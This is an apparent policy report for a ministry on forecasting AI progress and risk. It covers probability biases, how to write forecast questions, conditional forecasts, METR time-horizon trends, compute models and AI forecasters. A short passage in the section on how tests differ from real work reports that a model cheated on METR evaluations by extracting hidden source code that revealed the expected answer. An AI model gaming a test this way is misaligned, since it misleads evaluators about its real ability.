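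Psychologists have reproduced this "conjunction fallacy" many times, mostly with short puzzles about fictional people. They still disagree about how much of it is an error about probability and how much comes from how participants read the question. Participants make the error less often when they count people instead of estimating percentages. In a question about heart attacks in the same 1983 paper, 65% of participants made the error when they answered in percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated the number of people out of 100.

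Listing the parts of a category can also raise estimates of its probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%, so the separate estimates for all deaths added up to 126%. Estimates rise reliably when people judge each part separately. When people give one estimate for a category whose description lists examples, the result depends on the examples, and later experiments found that unusual ones can lower the estimate.

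A critic of AI could make it seem more dangerous by listing twelve kinds of catastrophe beside a single entry called "things go well", and a company could make it seem safer by listing twelve safeguards beside a single entry called "other failures". The ministry should ask for equal detail on both sides and check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

To judge how likely a detailed scenario is, it helps to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a 17% chance, even though every step is likely. But multiplying can also make a danger look too small. An analyst can split a scenario into ten steps and forget that early failures make later ones more likely, or that other routes lead to the same disaster. The 17% is the chance of one particular scenario,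 and the chance of the disaster may be higher.

### Distance, and other people's calm

People tend to worry less about harms that seem remote in time, place or likelihood. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. A survey cannot show which came first, since worry may also make a danger seem closer.

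*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they read. This may be reasonable, because present harms are more certain. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which suggests that a ministry can discuss a distant danger without making the public forget nearer ones. The experiments measured immediate reactions to headlines, so they do not show how such discussion would affect a ministry's budget two years later.

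Other people's behaviour also affects whether we treat something as an emergency. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had male students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors told to ignore it. In groups of three real participants, somebody reported it in 38% of groups, although at least one of three people acting independently should have done so almost every time. Each person apparently hid his own worry and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

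*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) pooled experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping on average, but less so in dangerous emergencies. The danger from AI is harder to see than a fight in the street, so it may not weaken the effect much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that experts could all stay calm until it was too late.

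Calm colleagues are sometimes right, and an official who always ignored them would raise many false alarms. Their calm should reassure the official only if it comes from examining the evidence rather than copying each other. The ministry can check this by having each adviser write down a probability before the meeting. It should also make one named official responsible for raising the alarm, so that nobody can assume someone else will.

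### What an hour of training achieves

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers between 2011 and 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a trial in which the project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training on base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases. In the first year the project also tested separate training in building scenarios, and later merged the two.

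*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reported that probability training made forecasts better calibrated and better at separating events that happened from those that did not. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the training over all four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.16. A 10% improvement would lower it to 0.144, the score of someone who always says about 83% and is right that often.

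An hour of training produced a modest but worthwhile gain in accuracy. Part of the gain may have come from effort, since trained volunteers updated their forecasts more often, though Kokotajlo reports that the training also appeared to improve accuracy directly. It is less clear which lessons helped. Of the principles that trained forecasters noted using, only the use of comparison classes, meaning similar past cases, was associated with better accuracy. Nobody had assigned the principles at random, so the forecasters who used comparison classes may simply have been better. Working in teams also improved accuracy, by an average of 23% over individuals.

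Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and no trial has tested whether training improves forecasts of ten or twenty-five years. Some benefits of training should still carry over to longer ranges. A forecaster who knows that a combined event cannot be more likely than one of its parts will avoid that mistake at any range. Comparison classes will help only where comparable cases exist, as they do for the spread of nuclear weapons but not for the arrival of AGI. Practice with feedback is the hardest part to transfer, because a forecaster predicting events in 2050 would get her score too late to learn from it. The ministry should train its advisers, but it should not expect a 10% improvement in their forecasts of AGI.

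### A checklist for the ministry

Before the officials rely on an estimate of a distant risk, they can ask:

- **Growth:** Has someone stated the doubling time, worked through the doublings one at a time and said what could stop them?
- **Accumulation:** Do the yearly risk and the risk over the whole period agree, and is the yearly risk likely to stay the same?
- **Rare events:** How many years without a disaster would we expect even if the risk were real, and has a recent briefing made it seem larger than it is?
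- **Stories and lists:** What is the chance of each step, what other routes lead to the same result, and do the alternatives add up to 100%?
- **Distance:** Would we spend the money if a harm of the same size and probability were due next year?
- **Other people's calm:** Did each adviser write down an estimate before hearing the others, and whose job is it to raise the alarm?

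## Writing forecast questions that can change a decision

The advisers can write down a probability before a meeting only if they all know what they are forecasting. The minister reasonably wants to know whether AI will become dangerous, but that doesn't work as a forecast question because nobody could prove an adviser's answer wrong.

Many old technology forecasts were ambiguous. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet fulfilled that forecast depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

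A usable question has a threshold, a date and a source of resolution, meaning the publication or person that will settle the answer. One of the minister's fears is that AI will break into computer networks, so the officials might ask:

*Before 1 January 2029, will the UK's AI Security Institute publish a test in which an AI model, without human help, takes control of a simulated company network of at least 50 computers in at least five of ten attempts?*

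The question also needs a second source, because a body that publishes test results today may not exist in ten years. The question covers only part of what the minister meant by "dangerous", so another could be whether a developer reports losing control of one of its systems. Officials will argue over where to set the thresholds, but that argument is worth having early because it shows what each of them fears.

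### How AI Impacts asked, and whom

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

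These two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but both questions included an instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed several about particular jobs, including surgeon, truck driver and a job the respondent expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for full automation.

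The surveys also gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a number of years, and gave the rest a number of years and asked for a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found in the raw answers that respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task gave a median of 20 years. But those asked for the probability 20 years ahead gave a median of only 30%, and the median reached 50% for 40 years ahead.

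Adamczewski also found that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the result for occupations, so most readers saw only the earlier date. When he pooled the two, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He used the median forecast where AI Impacts had used the mean, and says he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. Respondents disagreed so much that the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He therefore advises against quoting a single year, and an official who receives one should ask for at least the 20% and 80% dates as well.

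AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its main results. The table shows the year each combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

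The date for tasks barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But respondents in the later surveys put 15 of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016 further off. The table is therefore poor evidence of a steady trend that a ministry could extend. An official who still expects the next survey to give an earlier date should move her own estimate now.

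The choice of respondents matters as well. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 15% of them answered in 2023. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that those who didn't respond would have answered very differently, and found none that would change the results much. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. That makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means that most of these experts had not studied the question. About 10% replied to the 2024 survey. According to Portfolio, that survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

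A different group gave a much earlier date under almost the same definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which 73% said they had some experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half the group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

### Abilities, use and effects

Even a well-worded question can be about the wrong thing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capability (probably inside the company that developed it), its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and its measurable effect on jobs, productivity or security. Each needs its own question.

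| Target | Example question | Source of resolution | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will a model take over the simulated network before 2029? | Published government test | Whether to hire the forty engineers |
| Use | Will generative AI assist at least 15% of working hours in 2029? | National labour survey | Whether to inspect the firms that use AI |
| Effect | Will reported cybercrime losses in 2029 be at least twice those of 2026? | Police statistics | How much to spend on helping victims |

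A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, so the ministry cannot wait for the labour survey before it hires testers. A retraining scheme can follow the economic data more closely, because it is meant to respond to changes in employment.

Skill in forecasting one target may not carry over to another. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a set of forecasts for the previous year. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), but too low on revenue growth and too high on how prominent AI would become in public debate. A ministry that trusted these forecasters on politics because they were good at predicting test scores would have expected more public attention to AI than there was.

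### Conditional forecasts and causes

If an adviser tells a minister that the chance of a major AI-assisted attack by 2030 is 20%, the minister still does not know whether using her emergency powers would reduce it. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers make little use of forecasts, and recommend conditional forecasts that compare different policies or levels of investment.

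The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel for many forecasts that assume different rates of AI progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be roughly 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023.

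The forecast doesn't show that speeding up AI would save more than a million lives a year. Rapid progress may be more likely in a rich and peaceful world, where fewer people would die of malaria anyway. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with an election. A forecaster may think that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win.

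This could badly mislead the ministry. Suppose there is an even chance of a serious AI scare in the next two years, and the ministry passes its emergency powers 80% of the time after a scare and 20% of the time without one. Suppose also that the powers cut the risk of a later attack by a third, whether or not there was a scare.

| Chance of an attack | With the powers | Without the powers |
|---|---|---|
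| After a scare | 20% | 30% |
| After no scare | 4% | 6% |
| Overall | 17% | 11% |

An accurate conditional forecaster would report the bottom row, where attacks are more common with the powers than without them because governments mostly pass such powers when they are already in danger. After seeing that forecast, the minister might abandon a policy that works.

The officials can get closer to the causal answer by adding the scare to the condition and asking about each row separately. They could also ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the powers pass. The first method may miss other differences that nobody thought to include, and a prediction market can't settle a bet about a coin toss that never took place. A definite answer would require rerunning history with one thing changed. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying this inside Freeciv, a strategy game that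 researchers can reload from the same point as often as they like.

### What an answer is worth

An event can be a useful warning sign without causing the outcome it signals. A falling barometer does not cause storms, but a sailor can still learn from it. When the ministry wants a warning, it needs questions about events whose appearance or absence would change its estimate of something more important.

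Forecasters can look for such events using the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees. They start with a distant outcome and propose earlier events that might change their estimate of its likelihood. For each event, they estimate how likely it is, and how likely the distant outcome would be if the event did or did not happen. The tree branches on whether each event happens, and further questions can follow from each branch. The most informative events would change the estimate a lot and have a reasonable chance of both happening and not happening.

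The simplest tree has one event. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of transformative AI by 2032 at 30%. The indicator is an independent test, published by the end of 2028, in which an AI system completes a month-long software project without help. The advisers put the chance of this result at 70% if transformative AI is coming by 2032 and 20% if it isn't. In 100 imagined futures, the numbers work out as follows.

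| | Transformative AI by 2032 | None by 2032 | Total | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator appears | 21 | 14 | 35 | 21/35 = 60% |
| Indicator does not appear | 9 | 56 | 65 | 9/65 = 14% |

Now suppose the ministry is deciding whether to fund a safety programme that is worth its cost if the chance of transformative AI by 2032 is above 20%. The ministry's current estimate is 30%, so it would fund the programme. If the indicator appears, the estimate doubles to 60%, but the decision stays the same. Only the indicator's absence would change the decision, because the estimate would fall below 20% and the ministry would save the money.

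We can also estimate how much the answer is worth. Suppose the programme costs 10 million and prevents 50 million of damage if transformative AI arrives by 2032, and nothing otherwise, which would give a funding threshold of 20%. At a probability of 30%, funding it now has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 million. If the ministry could see the answer first and lose nothing by waiting, it would fund the programme only if the answer raised the probability to 60%. There is a 35% chance of that, so the expected net benefit would be 0.35 × (0.6 × 50 − 10) = 7 million. The answer is therefore worth 2 million, and a test that costs 3 million would not be worth commissioning for this decision alone.

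That value depends a lot on how often the indicator would fail to appear in futures with transformative AI. If it appeared in only 50% of those futures, its absence would lower the estimate to 21%. The ministry would then fund the programme whatever the answer, so the question would be worth nothing to it. The advisers should argue about the 70%, which is easy to overlook because discussion tends to focus on the 30%.

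The same indicator can be useful for one policy and useless for another. If the emergency powers are justified only above 50%, the ministry would pass them at 60% but not at 30% or 14%, so only the indicator's appearance would change its decision. The ministry would take a cheap precaution that is justified above 10% at all three probabilities, so neither answer would change that decision. An official can test a proposed question by writing down what the ministry would do after a yes and after a no. If the two are the same, the question may still be interesting, but it shouldn't take up the advisers' time.

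### How questions fail

Some questions go out of date almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, already matching the forecast for 2030.

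Scores can also saturate, which means the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. A saturated benchmark is a useless indicator, because the models would pass it in all 100 imagined futures and the estimate would stay at 30%. A question about when models will pass a demanding threshold may stay useful for longer than one about next year's score. Test designers can also keep adding new problems, but these may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores hard to compare over time.

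Other questions end in a dispute about the answer. The prediction "AGI 2027" seems likely to, because nobody has said what would count as AGI. Its publisher does grade its own forecasts, and Lee reports that of the ten it made the year before, two were right, three were wrong and five were partly right. A partly right forecast often contains two or more claims, and would have been easier to grade if its writer had separated them.

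The AI Impacts questions call an individual task, such as folding laundry, "feasible" when one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. That definition is sensible for finding out what researchers think, but if no laboratory tries, nobody can say for certain whether the forecast was right.

When no statistic will settle a question, its writers can name a panel of judges, but they must then be careful how they report the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert who is sure that 23 panellists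 in 100 will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of them will.

The last failure is to measure what is easy to measure. Prediction platforms need criteria that someone can verify, so they replace AGI with a list of specific achievements. A system can meet a narrow list before it can do most mental work, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates for AGI earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A ministry might count the AI incidents that companies report because those figures arrive every month, and end up measuring how willing companies are to report incidents.

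To guard against this, the officials can ask the minister whether she would stop worrying if every question on their list came back with a reassuring answer. If she would not, the list is missing something she cares about. If no agency measures it, writing a question for three named judges to settle is better than leaving it out.

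## Estimating how fast AI will advance

One of the ministry's warning signs was an AI system completing a month-long software project without help. The officials now want to know when that might happen and how soon AGI might follow. Analysts can count how often comparable events have happened, extend a trend, model the computing power behind the trend, pool people's judgments, or ask an AI system. Every method assumes that some part of the past will continue.

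### Base rates

The simplest estimate uses only how long people have been trying. AI research began as a field in 1956 and has gone about 70 years without producing AGI. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts, after n failures, as

m / (n + m + 1)

If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of AGI is 10/81, or 12%, within ten years and 25% within 24 years.

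The weakest assumption is that each year counts as one attempt. AI companies now spend far more in a year than the whole field did in the 1960s. Suppose we instead count a fixed amount of research as one attempt, and the world does as much AI research in the next ten years as in the previous 70. Then m equals n, and the same history gives about a 50% chance of AGI within ten years.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that forecasters who start from a base rate and adjust it slightly do well in most fields but seem to do badly on AI. They might have done better there by relying on a single big idea, such as that models improve predictably as developers add computing power. A base rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but the ministry has better evidence.

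### METR's time-horizon series

Many forecasters now start from METR's measurements of the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how success declines as tasks get longer, which we can write as

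p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, p is 50%, but the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

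The table shows how the best models' horizons have grown. Most of the figures come from METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
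| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January update, the doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The horizon grows nearly fourfold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89.

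The intervals widen towards the end because few of the test tasks are still hard for the newest models. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the result "extremely noisy". METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest.

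The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its tests in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The weakest assumption in any extrapolation is that the curve will keep its shape. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of the slowdown that would suggest an S-shaped curve. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, and METR points out that small changes in early data lead to very different estimates of where such a curve would level off. Officials therefore cannot work out from the data how far away a ceiling is.

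### From sixteen hours to a working year

To extend the trend, an analyst counts the doublings between today's horizon and the target, then multiplies by the doubling time:

time = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

A 16-hour horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, and seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table gives the months from March 2026 to each length at METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, and at a four-month doubling time, which is close to what the AI Futures Project assumed in April. It also repeats the calculation from both ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview, and from the model's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

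| Starting horizon | Target task | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | Month | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| | Year | 20 | 28 | 45 |
| 8.5 hours (50%) | Month | 13 | 17 | 28 |
| | Year | 23 | 32 | 51 |
| 55 hours (50%) | Month | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| | Year | 15 | 21 | 33 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes (80%) | Month | 17 | 23 | 37 |
| | Year | 27 | 37 | 60 |

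With a doubling time of four months, a model would have an even chance of completing a month-long task in spring 2027 and a year-long one in summer 2028. Across the whole table, the dates range from August 2026 to spring 2029 for month-long tasks and from summer 2027 to early 2031 for year-long ones.

The estimated date when AI can complete the year-long task depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Raising the starting point from 8.5 to 55 hours brings the date forward by 11 months if the doubling time is four months. With a starting point of 16 hours, switching from the slowest doubling time to the fastest brings it forward by about two years. So the ministry would learn more from measuring the trend better than from getting a more exact score for the latest model.

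Requiring 80% reliability sets the forecast back by 2.4 doublings, or seven to fifteen months. Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. A curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons would put its 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring one properly would take many more short tasks, but it expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend.

In November 2026, METR published harder tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to a press report on the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Extending that trend from 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra, gives month-long tasks in spring 2027 and year-long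 ones in spring 2028. These dates are close to those in the table's four-month column, and they suggest that the table's earliest date, August 2026, is wrong.

### How the tests differ from real work

A 40-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a week of an employee's work. METR times people who are new to each task, whom it compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project could finish much faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with instructions that specify exactly what counts as success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks rarely involve penalties for mistakes or working with anyone else, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

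A measure can be wrong about the level of an ability and still show how fast that ability is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* helps to check this by estimating how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

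We can fit METR's curve to these figures by taking three and six hours as typical lengths. This gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. That growth is only slightly slower than on METR's tests, but the October horizon is about one-seventeenth of Astra's 40 hours. If the trend continued, OpenAI's agents would have an even chance of completing a month-long research task in spring 2029, two years later than projected from the tests.

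The horizons are shorter at higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate the OpenAI figure by a factor of 33, and argues that the gap is widening. The curves fitted above are consistent with his estimates, putting the 80% horizon at roughly 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October, although these lengths are well outside the range of the data.

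The relevant figure depends on the harm. A criminal who uses AI to attack a network can try again after a failure, so the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide for the ministry's testers. An office that wants AI to process benefit claims needs a much higher success rate, so the slower trend matters more.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November tests included some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check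 its answers, but a computer can rarely check answers that depend on judgment.

Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

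### Compute-based models

Compute-based models try to explain a trend, not just extend it, by estimating how much computing power AI needs and when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) made this approach influential. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing the training to biological processes. One comparison used the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, which is about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ a second for about 10⁹ seconds. Another used all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations.

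In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She weighted several estimates, including one based on the computation a human brain does while growing up and others based on how much data neural networks need. Then she projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, training methods would improve and spending would grow. Her median estimate for when transformative AI would arrive was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

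The comparisons were the weakest part. The two above differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If better chips, better methods and higher spending together multiply the available computation by ten every year, the two comparisons give dates 17 years apart. If each tenfold increase takes three years, the dates are 51 years apart. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the figure for a human childhood, and GPT-4 was not transformative. So the lowest comparison was too low, at least for the training methods of the time, but we can't tell from this which of the higher ones is right.

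The AI Futures Project's current model relies less on biology. It measures present ability by METR's horizon and projects that horizon forward as computing power and research effort grow. The user has to choose the horizon at which AI can take over all the programming at an AI company. Once AI reaches it, the company improves its methods faster, and the better AI that results speeds up research again. A later stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

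Nobody has observed an AI company that runs without human programmers, so the task horizon AI would need for this is a guess. Someone who chooses one month will get a much earlier date than someone who chooses ten years. Naam's figures are a reason to choose a longer horizon, because an AI that passes a month-long test may manage only short tasks in a real company. The evidence on judgment matters for research taste, since designing a useful evaluation is close to what AI learns in the forecasting model.

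### Whether progress will speed up or slow down

Some evidence supports the feedback loop. METR spent eleven weeks examining data inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on Anthropic's own ability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

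Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

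*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers have recently increased the share of their computing power that they use for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. That share was small at first, and once it is sizeable, they cannot keep raising it so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time in November does not yet show a slowdown.

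The officials can see how much the forecast depends on the doubling time by letting it change from one doubling to the next. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The table below shows how long the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would then take.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Months to a working year |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 21 |
| The same | 28 |
| 10% longer | 38 |

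The 10% difference would be almost invisible after two doublings, when the ministry would have to decide which row it was in. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, as in the first row, infinitely many would fit into 40 months. Something would have to stop the process before then, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be sped up. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

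### Pooled judgment

Experts can account for things that no model includes, such as wars or a loss of investors. Pooling their answers assumes that they do not all make the same error. This is the method's weakest assumption, because many AI forecasters read the same charts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, both report the median answer. Metaculus forecasters can change their answers at any time, but the panel's answers date from its last survey, in April and May 2026. That was before GPT-6 Astra was public and before METR had examined Anthropic.

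### AI systems as forecasters

The newest source of forecasts is AI. Several start-ups, including FutureSearch and Mantic, build software that helps a language model gather evidence and turn it into a probability. Researchers have to test these systems on events that haven't happened yet for the test to be fair, because a model's training data may cover past ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench does this with a continually updated set of questions, and the Metaculus Cup is a tournament on current events.

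According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans at both by 2026. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. This makes good short-range forecasts much cheaper and faster to get. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer the ministry's questions about next year's chip exports the same afternoon.

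The weakest assumption in using AI to forecast the arrival of AGI is that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Nobody has tested AI forecasters over decades. One possible test is to remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and then ask it to forecast them. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters.

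AI systems, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. The institute's researchers say that telling a system to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't fix this, because the system raises its answers to every question about AI without working out the implications. The ministry can use AI forecasters for the short-range inputs to its estimate, such as next year's investment, but should not treat one as an independent authority on AGI.

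### Combining the forecasts

The main forecasts are for different events, so officials need to read the definitions before comparing the dates. The AI Futures Project's date is the median estimate of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who in April moved it forward from late 2029.

| Forecast in 2026 | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (April) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Mid-2028 |
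| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July) | One system passes a short list of tests, including an exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July) | One system passes a harder list, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
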